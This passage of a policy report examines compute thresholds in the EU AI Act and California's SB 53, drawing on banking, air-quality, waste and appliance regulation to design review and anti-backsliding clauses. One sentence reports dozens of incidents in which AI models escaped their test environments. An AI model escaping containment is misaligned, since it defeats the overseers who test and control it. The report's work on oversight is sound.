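Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that always uses a tenth of the leader's compute crosses any fixed threshold about seventeen months after the leader, and one that uses a hundredth crosses it just under three years after the leader. Raising a threshold tenfold therefore delays coverage of the same companies by about seventeen months.

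Growth in training compute could slow. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects run length to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers could respond by using more chips at once.

Meanwhile, the compute needed for any given capability falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how this is usually measured. If a new training technique lets developers reach the same performance with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is a factor of three. Multiplying that gain by the compute actually used gives "effective compute", the amount developers would have needed for the same performance with the old techniques.

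*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 by tracking the falling price of running open-weight models and dividing out the falling price of hardware. This third estimate measures the efficiency of using models, so its agreement with the others is weaker evidence than it seems.

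At these rates, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take between 1.6 × 10^23 and 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026. How the Commission should respond depends on what it wants the threshold to achieve. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP in 2023, with compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold each year.

| Aim | Yearly change in the number | Number for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep covering the capabilities that 10^25 FLOP bought in 2023 | Divide by 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | Probably hundreds of models |
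| Keep the text stable | None | 10^25 | More models each year |
| Stay equally close to the frontier | Multiply by 5 | 1.25 × 10^27 | Only the very largest models |

The highest number, 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, is more than 3,000 times the lowest, 3.7 × 10^23. The lowest would barely distinguish risky models from ordinary ones, because the Commission already uses 10^23 as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all, and in May 2025 Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above that level. The highest would cover none of the training runs that Epoch AI lists, because it is more than twice the compute of the largest, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

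The efficiency rate may also be much too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. On that measure, the compute required falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages across levels. A rule-maker worried about capable models falling below the threshold should take this seriously, because the models that need the least compute fall below it first. The requirement drops from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 in fourteen months at the lower rate and ten at the higher. But the method relies on rough compute estimates and benchmark scores, and some small models score well because they learned from the outputs of much larger ones. It would be a mistake to extrapolate these rates over several years.

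### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold covers every model above a fixed level of capability or risk. A relative threshold covers models near the current frontier and moves with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits for "frontier" systems and defines them relatively, as those whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art.

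The AI Act's definition is relative too, although its 10^25 threshold looks absolute. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the "most advanced" models. Hacker and colleagues object that manipulation, discrimination and false information can also spread widely from far less advanced models. The definition also lets a provider argue that its unchanged model is no longer covered once rivals have moved ahead, and this argument gets stronger as rivals improve.

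Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. By December 2026, the model was well over a year behind the state of the art. A rule that covers only models within a year of the state of the art would no longer cover it, even though it can still give whatever help with these weapons it could give in 2025.

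A relative rule should keep covering a model until its provider shows that the risk has fallen. There are decent arguments for exempting old models. Inspectors are scarce, and unknown dangers are most likely to appear in new models. If anyone can download an equally capable model, controlling the old one achieves little. Defences may also have improved. But a regulator can check these claims case by case, and the passage of a year doesn't establish any of them.

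Relative thresholds also make planning harder, because a company's duties depend on what its competitors release. A fixed compute threshold is at least predictable. Bertuzzi describes the Article 51 decision as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability.

A designer can reduce the conflict by attaching different duties to different thresholds. Light duties, such as notifying the regulator and sending it test results, can start at a low compute threshold that rarely changes. Heavier ones, such as outside evaluation, can start nearer the frontier. Particular dangerous abilities can trigger safeguards whatever the model's size or age. The regulator can then raise the threshold for the heavier duties and still receive the evidence it would need to tell whether it had gone too far.

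### Compute spent after training

Developers can also make a finished model perform better by using more compute at inference, when the model is run. The model writes a longer chain of reasoning, or produces many answers and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training for a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 for a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. The second model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold. The paper compares the AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference.

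The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason should count toward cumulative training compute under Article 51, because Recital 111 includes computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data. The compute a model uses to answer customers does not count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that Article 51 covers reasoning models only if its phrase about cumulative training compute is stretched quite far, which is too pessimistic about the reinforcement learning.

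Adding inference compute to the total would not help much. It depends on how many customers a company has and grows for as long as they use the model, so a popular chatbot could cross any threshold through ordinary use. A better approach is to test the model with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford. If it then shows high-impact capabilities, Article 51 already covers it, whatever its training compute. Such models are hard to find, however. Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores because heavy inference might have distorted the relationship between the two, so outsiders are losing one of their few ways to check what developers report.

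### What happened when Congress raised a bank threshold

American banking has a well-documented recent case of lawmakers raising a safety threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests, liquidity standards and plans for an orderly failure. Many people thought this threshold was too low, including Barney Frank, one of the law's two main sponsors. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), urged the Senate to raise it, arguing that mid-sized banks like his did not pose systemic risks.

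Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in May 2018 with bipartisan support. The law immediately freed banks below $100 billion from the stricter standards and let the Federal Reserve keep applying them to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed made little use of that power. Its October 2019 "tailoring" rules sorted large banks into four categories and relaxed liquidity and capital requirements for most of the smaller ones. Lael Brainard, a Fed governor, voted against them. The law alone would have allowed the Fed to keep SVB under tougher standards, so both steps mattered for what followed.

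SVB's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, mostly on deposits from technology start-ups. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day. By the following morning they had asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank. Two days later the government invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all of SVB's depositors, although the 2018 law had placed the bank below the threshold for automatic systemic-risk supervision.

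The Fed published its review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, on 28 April 2023. The review blamed SVB's board and managers first, then the Fed's own supervisors, who had been slow to see the bank's weaknesses and make it fix them. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The review also found that the 2019 rules, and a change in supervisory culture that came with them, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

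Some of the effects of the 2019 rules can be put in numbers.

- Under the earlier rules SVB would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires enough easily sold assets to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that it would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023.
- SVB would have had to count unrealised losses on bonds that it might sell, which would have reduced its capital by about $1.9 billion at the end of 2022.
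- The Fed would have included SVB in its stress tests earlier. Under the 2019 rules, the bank's first test was due in 2024.

There is a strong case that management and speed mattered more. SVB had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, dropped hedges that would have protected it against rising interest rates, and failed its own liquidity tests. Supervisors already had the power to act on all of this. SVB also lost, or was about to lose, about 85% of its deposits in two days, and no thirty-day standard assumes anything close to that. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, customers had withdrawn about $17 billion over ten days. About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw before others did. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, blamed poor risk management and deficient supervision, and objected that the Fed's review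 was the work of a single member of the Board.

The older rules would not have fully protected SVB either. Its larger loss, about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, would not have counted against its capital under either version of the rules. The Fed's stress scenarios in those years assumed falling interest rates, so an earlier stress test could easily have missed the problem.

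Still, a liquidity shortfall in December 2022 would have breached a binding rule three months before the run. SVB would have had to respond, and supervisors would have had something firmer than another finding on top of the existing 31. The review concluded that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The evidence supports little beyond that. Signature and First Republic, two other banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, failed within two months of SVB, but their failures are weaker evidence against raising the threshold than they appear. Neither had a holding company, so Dodd-Frank's original $50 billion threshold had never applied to them.

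Total assets were also a poor measure of the danger at SVB, which came from uninsured deposits and long-term bonds. Because the rules used average assets and allowed time to adjust, the fast-growing bank would have had its first Fed stress test about three years after it passed $100 billion in assets. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years, so under an AI rule with a similar transition period, companies would be tested on models several generations old.

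## Writing review clauses that lead to action

Article 51(3) of the AI Act sets no date for reconsidering the compute threshold. A review clause fills this gap by requiring officials to re-examine a rule at a set time or after a set event. But officials can miss a deadline or meet it with a document that nobody reads, so a drafter should first decide what happens under the law if nobody acts. Review clauses fall into four types, depending on that decision.

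| Type | If nobody acts | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | The rule stays as it is | Anyone who prefers the present text |
| Duty to decide | The rule stays as it is until a court orders a decision | Anyone who prefers the present text, until somebody sues |
| Automatic tightening | A stricter rule takes effect | The people whom the rule protects |
| Expiry | The rule ends | Opponents of the rule |

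Inaction is a likely outcome of any review, because legislators are busy and, as Jacob Hacker observed of American social programmes, opponents of an update need only block it. The default outcome if legislators do nothing therefore determines which side has to assemble a majority.

### Report only: SB 53 and the EU's review clauses

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the Legislature every year on whether to change three definitions that determine whom the law covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explained that these reviews are needed because the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even though US government tests had found them far more vulnerable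 to hijacking than similar American models.

The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of interested groups, and whether a definition is predictable for developers, simple to apply and possible for outsiders to verify. These criteria are sensible, but none of them concerns the danger from models that a definition leaves out. The stated aim is for "frontier model" to keep applying to models at the frontier, which makes the threshold relative. The department could therefore follow its instructions and still recommend a higher threshold every January, which would exempt models that are no less dangerous than before.

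The Legislature need not respond to the report. Earlier proposals went further, but in under two years they went from requiring updates to the definitions, to allowing them, to only advising on them. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. By September 2025 legislators had replaced that power with the annual report, a change that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists among several meant to address opponents' concerns.

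A review that only advises legislators may be enough in California. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could probably update the law when needed. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree, so the group thinks a federal version would have to let an agency adjust its coverage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for the laws it says should follow.

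On 18 November 2026, California officials recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing, a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) attributes the urgency to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Newsom had convened the experts behind the proposals by executive order. These are still recommendations, but incidents and a willing governor prompted them before the scheduled review had produced its first report. A drafter can build on that by making a serious incident start a review automatically.

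SB 53's clause has no track record yet, but the EU has used similar clauses for many years. *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (European Court of Auditors, 2018) covers reviews due between 2013 and 2016 from the Commission departments for the environment, industry, home affairs and health. Review clauses were common, appearing in 32 of the 34 laws adopted in those fields between mid-2014 and the end of 2016. But the Commission delivered 69 of 85 reviews late, by just over a year on average, and rarely told lawmakers why.

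Of 88 finished reviews, 79 gave clear conclusions or next steps. But the Parliament reacted to only 17 of 77 reports within six months, and the Council to 27. The auditors took the reaction figures from agendas and minutes, and cautioned that lawmakers could still use a report later or elsewhere. They also found that none of the four departments routinely reported on whether anyone had taken the next steps.

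Poor drafting caused part of the trouble. Clauses called for a "review", an "evaluation of the implementation" or a "report on the implementation and impact" without defining any of them, so the Commission could not be sure what lawmakers wanted. One clause required an evaluation after three years, while another required a simpler report after ten. Nine of the 34 laws did not require member states to collect the data a review would need. The Commission's own guidance recommends three full years of data before an evaluation. That is reasonable for noise or food safety, but three years covers several generations of AI models.

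One ignored review concerned car emissions. In November 2013 the Commission acknowledged that its laboratory tests might not represent real driving, so cars could emit more on the road than the limits allowed. Two months later it published the impact assessment for a new vehicle emissions law without taking the finding into account. In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the test. The reviewers had not predicted cheating, but road tests, the obvious response to their finding, would have made the cheating much harder to hide.

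### A duty to decide: the US Clean Air Act

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common air pollutants. Since 1977 the Act has required it to complete a "thorough review" of each limit every five years and make whatever revisions are appropriate. The EPA may leave a limit unchanged, but it has to publish that decision, give reasons and defend them in court if challenged.

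- A committee of seven outside members, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, reviews the evidence and recommends a limit. If the EPA proposes something different, it must explain why.
- The limit must be "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets the limit. Cost matters later, when states choose how to meet it.
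- Anyone can sue the EPA for missing a deadline, and a judge can then set a new one.

The annual limit on fine particles, which contribute to heart and lung disease, is an example of how these provisions work. The figures are in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Year | Annual limit | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15, the first limit | The American Lung Association had sued over a missed deadline |
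| 2006 | 15, unchanged | The committee had advised 13 to 14, and in 2009 a court rejected the EPA's reasons |
| 2012 | 12 | States and health groups had sued over a missed deadline |
| 2020 | 12, unchanged | The committee had split |
| 2024 | 9 | A new administration had reopened the 2020 decision early |

The EPA never kept to the five-year schedule. After 1997 its reviews took nine, six and eight years. But the limit fell by 40% over 27 years, partly because of lawsuits over late or badly reasoned decisions. The lawsuits could force the agency to decide but could not determine what it decided, and in 2020 it considered the evidence and kept the limit at 12.

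In November 2025 the EPA, now under President Trump, stopped defending the 2024 limit in a case brought by industry groups and several states, and asked the court to strike the limit down. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Revokes Defense of Stricter Fine Particle Pollution Rule* (2025) reported that the agency argued the previous administration had relied on an incomplete review. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, points out that a win would have let the EPA avoid the rulemaking normally needed to rescind a rule. That rulemaking would have been difficult because the EPA would have had to argue that a weaker limit was enough to protect health, although the science committee had unanimously found 12 inadequate and most of its members had favoured 8 to 10.

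In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), decided on 26 June, the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the limit of 9. It held that the Act requires a "thorough review" every five years but not for every revision made in between. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) noted that the present EPA can now also use this shorter route to reopen the limit, although any new limit would still have to meet the health test.

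The EPA also missed its deadline for identifying the areas that exceed the new limit, the step that obliges states to clean them up. Seventeen campaign groups and ten states sued. On 17 July 2026 a federal judge ordered the agency to finish by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The EPA began consulting states in October but said it did not believe the limit should take effect. The limit was still in force on 17 November, with two petitions before the Supreme Court, according to Jones's *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (2026). The petition published by the Kentucky Attorney General challenges both early revisions and the exclusion of cost.

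### Automatic tightening: American hazardous waste

Congress used a harsher default in 1984. It distrusted the EPA, whose head had resigned the year before in a scandal over toxic-waste clean-up. It amended the hazardous-waste law to require the agency to write treatment standards that wastes had to meet before companies could bury them. It also attached consequences for delay, which lawyers called "hammers".

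The law was lenient about the first two batches of wastes, whose standards were due in August 1988 and June 1989. If the EPA had no standard ready for a waste, companies could keep burying it at better-built sites, provided they certified that they had no practical alternative. The EPA left many of these wastes without standards. But from 8 May 1990, the law would ban land disposal of any listed waste that still lacked one. The EPA signed the last batch of standards that day.

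Companies usually gain when a regulation is late, but the threat of a ban gave them a reason to want the EPA to finish, because a late regulation would have left them with waste that they could not legally bury. The deadline did not guarantee good decisions. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit threw out parts of the 1990 standards, partly because they let companies dilute some wastes instead of properly treating them, and in 1996 Congress reversed much of the ruling's effect. The EPA also had a known list of wastes and treatment methods that mostly existed already, whereas an AI regulator facing a similar deadline might have no reliable test to adopt.

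### Expiry: the chemical-plant security programme

In 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security temporary power to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, high-risk plants had to assess their weaknesses, follow an approved security plan and admit inspectors. Congress renewed the programme repeatedly, often for short periods.

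On 25 July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme again, and the main chemical trade association also wanted it to continue. In the Senate, a bill can pass within days only if no member objects, and Senator Rand Paul objected. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July, ending the Department of Homeland Security's power to inspect about 3,200 plants. Two years later Congress had still not restored it.

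The programme had an expiry date, so one senator's objection to renewing it was enough to end it without a vote in Congress. Plants no longer had to report their stocks of dangerous chemicals, so the government lost the information it would need to tell whether security had worsened.

Romano wants sunset clauses in crisis laws, and an expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law. Expiry dates also suit laws that give the government powers people need protection from. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which permits surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, expires unless Congress renews it. Members who wanted to limit the FBI's use of the data won some restrictions in the 2018 and 2024 renewals.

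For a safety rule, the same mechanism works against the people the law protects. If Coffee is right that public attention fades while the industry's does not, a rule that expires five years after a crisis will come up for renewal when support is weak. Sunset reviews also take up legislators' time. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 states followed within five years, but many later suspended or repealed their laws. Expiry dates in AI law are better placed on exemptions, grace periods and waivers, so that companies have to persuade legislators to renew them.

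### Article 112 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 112 contains the AI Act's main review requirements. The 2026 amendment left its text unchanged. The Commission carries out all the reviews.

| Paragraph | Subject | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annex III's high-risk uses and Article 5's prohibitions | Every year while the Commission's delegated powers last | Report only |
| 2 | Annex III's area headings, the list of systems with transparency duties, and supervision | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Report only |
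| 3 | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs an AI agency | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | Report, with a proposal "where appropriate" |
| 5 | The AI Office's powers and resources | By 2 August 2028 | Report only |
| 6 | Standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Report only |
| 7 | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | By 2 August 2028, then every three years | Evaluation only |
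| 13 | Enforcement | By 2 August 2031 | Report, with a proposal "where appropriate" |

The remaining paragraphs govern how the Commission does this work. Paragraph 4 lists what the reports under paragraph 2 must examine, including national authorities' staff and funding and the fines they have imposed. Under paragraph 8, national authorities must provide information, and under paragraph 9, the Commission must take account of the views of the AI Board, the Parliament, the Council and other relevant bodies. Paragraph 11 requires the AI Office to develop a method for assessing risk, and paragraph 12 protects the special arrangements of sectors such as aviation. Paragraph 10 requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary". This comes closest to a duty to decide, but it sets no deadline and lets the Commission judge whether amendments are necessary.

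None of the seven reviews tightens anything automatically, and none ends a rule. The annual review under paragraph 1 has come closest to producing action. The European Union's 2026 amendment cites it in explaining why legislators added bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. But legislators had already reopened the Act to postpone other provisions, so they had a bill to attach the bans to. In another year, legislators might have taken much longer to act on the same finding.

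Paragraph 1 also has the weakness that its annual reviews last only as long as the delegated powers in Article 97. If the Parliament or the Council blocked their renewal in 2029, the yearly check on the prohibitions would apparently stop too, even though the Commission has no delegated power over the prohibitions.

The 2026 amendment also upset the timetable, because legislators postponed the high-risk rules but not the reviews. Four reviews are due by 2 August 2028, the day the rules for AI in regulated products begin to apply. By then the Commission will have eight months' experience of the rules for Annex III uses and none of the rules for products, so it will be able to judge whether authorities have hired enough staff but will have little evidence of whether the rules work.

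Article 112 does not mention the compute threshold in Article 51. The first required review of the threshold is the 2029 review of the whole Act, when the number will be six years old. The scientific panel also has no specific role in any of the reviews, except as one of the "other relevant bodies".

If the Commission ignored these dates, the EU treaties would allow the Parliament, the Council or a member state to sue it for failure to act. A 2012 law on biocides (pest-killing and disinfecting products) required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date, arguing that it first needed an impact assessment. Sweden sued, with the Parliament and the Council in support, and won in December 2015. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. That law required the Commission to adopt a specific measure,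 but under Article 112 a court could at most order it to produce a report. Individuals and campaign groups can rarely bring such cases.

### What effective reviews cost

The Clean Air Act's health test is probably its most important feature, because it determines which arguments count. Article 51(3) and SB 53 have no such test and tie their definitions to the state of the technology. A similar test for AI might require the threshold to cover every model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, whatever newer models can do.

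Such a test excludes considerations that matter. Economists including Kenneth Arrow urged the Supreme Court in *Whitman* to let the EPA weigh costs. Scientists have also found no clearly harmless level of fine particles, so health alone cannot justify any particular limit above zero. Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant argued in *Shifting Sands* (2004) that the EPA presented policy choices about acceptable risk as science. An AI regulator would face the same criticism, since almost any capable model gives some help to someone who would misuse it. Legislators can reduce the problem by stating in the law how much risk they will accept, but they are often reluctant to do so.

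Outside scientists make it harder for an agency to ignore evidence, but they add months to each review, and whoever appoints them can influence their advice. The EPA disbanded its expert panel on particle pollution in 2018, and new administrations dismissed the whole advisory committee in 2021 and 2025. Fixed, staggered terms and appointment by a body other than the regulator would help limit that influence. In AI, there are few experts and many have worked for the companies concerned, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule could leave a panel short of people who know how the newest models work.

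A right to sue takes up agency staff time and lets plaintiffs influence which deadlines the agency meets first. Companies can sue too. The right is still worth having, because without it the EPA could have left the limit at 15 indefinitely by never finishing a review.

A default that favours protection carries the greatest risk of error, because it takes effect without anyone deciding that it is right. It has to be unpleasant enough that companies want a decision, but mild enough that legislators will not cancel it before it applies. They would probably cancel a total ban on releasing models. A workable clause for a compute threshold might read as follows.

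1. By 1 March each year, the scientific panel publishes its view on whether the threshold still covers every model with the dangerous abilities that the law names.
2. By 1 June, the regulator decides whether to change the threshold and explains any departure from the panel's advice.
3. If the regulator misses that date, the threshold for light duties, such as notification and sharing test results, falls to a third of its value, which roughly offsets one year's gain in algorithmic efficiency. The threshold for heavier duties stays where it is.
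4. If a model below the threshold causes a serious incident, the regulator must make the same decision within 90 days.
5. Anyone affected can ask a court to enforce these dates.

Under this clause a regulator can still raise the threshold, but only by making a decision that it has to defend. A threshold that falls too far is harder to correct, because a regulator that wanted wider coverage could miss its deadline on purpose, and small developers would have to sue to get a decision. Limiting the automatic change to light duties keeps the burden on those developers small, although after three missed years the threshold would be 27 times lower and would cover many ordinary models.

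## Barring revisions that lower protection

Even a strict review clause lets a regulator loosen a rule if its reasons hold up in court. An anti-backsliding clause forbids this or allows it only under certain conditions. Lawmakers use one when they want an agency to keep a rule up to date but do not trust the agency, or the next administration, to resist pressure to weaken the rule.

A drafter has to settle four matters. The first is the baseline for judging a revision, which could be the original statute, the strictest standard since, or the protection people get in practice. The second is who makes the comparison, which is usually the agency that wants the change. The third is who bears the burden of proof, which decides the result when evidence is thin. The fourth is who outside the agency has the right to sue, since the agency could otherwise ignore the clause.

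### SEER 13 and *NRDC v. Abraham*

The leading American example of a bar on weaker revisions is the law on household appliance efficiency. In 1978 Congress told the Department of Energy to set binding efficiency standards for appliances, and in 1983 the department decided that nine priority products needed no standards. A federal appeals court rejected that decision for eight of them. In 1987 Congress wrote the first standards into the statute itself, adopting a compromise between the appliance industry and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The department had to review the standards on a schedule but could not weaken them. Under the statute, the Secretary of Energy "may not prescribe any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a covered product or "decreases the minimum required energy efficiency". The same bar applies to limits on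 the water that showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals use.

Congress set the minimum efficiency for most central air conditioners at SEER 10. SEER, the seasonal energy efficiency ratio, is the cooling a unit delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. The Department of Energy had to decide by January 1994 whether to raise the minimum but missed the deadline by seven years. On 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president, it published a standard of SEER 13 that the Clinton administration had prepared. Manufacturers had until January 2006 to comply.

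The new administration postponed the rule's formal effective date on 2 February, without asking for public comment, and suspended it indefinitely on 20 April. In May 2002 it withdrew SEER 13 and adopted SEER 12, a change that would lose a third of the energy savings, according to NRDC's *DOE Shift on Air Conditioners*. It also issued a definition under which the clause would protect a standard only after the effective date had passed and the department had finished any reconsideration. NRDC, consumer groups and ten states sued.

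The parties disputed when the clause began to protect a standard, not whether 12 was lower than 13. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that protection began on publication and struck down the cut to 12.

- Manufacturers get years to comply with a new standard. If the clause protected only standards already in force for them, the department could cancel each new one during the gap.
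- The department controlled both events in its definition. By reconsidering every new standard, or suspending its effective date, it could have kept the clause from ever applying. The judges found it implausible that Congress had let an agency control a limit on its own power.
- The statute gave the department no power to reconsider a published standard. Anyone whom a standard would harm, including a manufacturer who thought it too strict, had 60 days to challenge it in an appeals court. The industry's trade association had already done so.

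The court added that the department would have lost even under its own definition, because it had made the February delay without the required public comment. Manufacturers had to meet SEER 13 from 2006.

### The Clean Water Act's exceptions

The appliance clause has no exception for mistakes. The Clean Water Act's clause, which Congress also added in 1987, has several. Factories and sewage works need a permit to discharge pollutants into rivers and lakes, and must renew it at least every five years. The renewed permit generally may not set a looser limit than the old one, so the baseline is each plant's own previous permit. The rule protects limits that officials set case by case before national guidelines existed for an industry, and limits that protect the quality of the water receiving the discharge. Officials may loosen a limit in these circumstances:

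- The plant has changed substantially since it got the permit.
- New information has appeared that would have justified a looser limit at the time. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count.
- Officials made a technical or legal mistake when they set a limit case by case.
- Events outside the operator's control make a looser limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy exists.
- The operator installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still could not meet the limit.
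- The operator has obtained one of several variances that the Act allows.

A separate provision allows some further loosening of limits that are based on water quality. But no exception permits a limit looser than current national guidelines, or one that would make the water fail its quality standard.

Excluding revised regulations and test methods prevents an agency from rewriting its own guidance and then citing the revision as new evidence. An AI law could copy this exclusion, so that a regulator could not switch to an easier benchmark and use that alone to excuse a developer from a safeguard. The exclusion would sometimes be too strict, because a new test may show that an old one measured the wrong thing.

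Changing a measure can also leave existing safeguards without a legal basis. When the EPA replaced its one-hour limit on ozone with an eight-hour limit, it rewrote the controls tied to the old one. In *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had violated the Clean Air Act's anti-backsliding provision by dropping a safeguard from its rules on new sources of pollution. A regulator that replaced the AI Act's compute threshold with a capability test would similarly have to decide whether to keep safeguards for models that only the old threshold covered.

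### The appliance clause in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, and 24 of the planned actions concerned efficiency standards. The department gave several arguments that the anti-backsliding clause did not prohibit these changes.

The department's most far-reaching argument was that the clause prevents it only from going below the standards that Congress wrote into the statute, so it can undo anything it added later. For ovens, a proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would leave only a ban, in force since 1990, on constantly burning pilot lights in gas models with a power cord. The department also proposed a general policy of eliminating any standard that a statute does not require.

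Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) gives the main textual replies to the department's narrow reading. The clause protects every "covered product", including products that the department added and for which Congress set no standard. The next subsection also uses "maximum" for standards that the department writes. Since *Loper Bright*, the department cannot count on a court to defer to its reading. A Senate committee's 1987 report gives the department some support, because it described the floor as the standards "established by the legislation". But the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) found that the narrow reading seemed to conflict with *Abraham*.

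The department also argued that rescinding a standard is different from amending it, according to ACHR News' *DOE Puts 47 Regulations on the Chopping Block*. On that reading, it could not lower SEER 13 to SEER 12 but could abolish SEER 13, which is hard to reconcile with the clause's purpose. In its *Energy Conservation Program* (2025) notice, the department asked whether the clause applied to battery chargers at all, since they are not on the statute's list of covered products and have no statutory minimum.

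The department's case is stronger on water limits for dishwashers and washing machines. A federal appeals court had doubted that Congress ever let the department regulate the water these machines use, and an anti-backsliding clause does little to protect a standard that the agency had no power to set.

By August 2026, 21 of the 24 actions were proposals, one was a request for information and two were final rules in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). The clause may have slowed the department, but rulemaking is slow anyway, so these numbers are weak evidence that it did.

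Opponents of the standards had more success with the Congressional Review Act, which Congress and the president used to cancel three recent standards, for certain gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. The Act limits reissuing a cancelled rule, so it is now harder to tighten the standards for these products.

The department could also withdraw a standard before the clause began to protect it. In 2025 it withdrew a rule on electric motors that it had signed and released, with support from manufacturers, but never published in the Federal Register. Under *Abraham*, the clause protects a standard only once it is published, so a new administration can sometimes withdraw standards that its predecessor did not publish in time. In 2019, however, another appeals court ordered the department to publish four standards that it had signed in 2016 and then withheld.

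An administration can also stop defending a standard in court, as the EPA did with its limit on fine particles. In June 2026 the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider its approval of efficiency standards for furnaces and commercial water heaters in light of the government's new position (Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court revives gas industry fight over Biden efficiency regs*).

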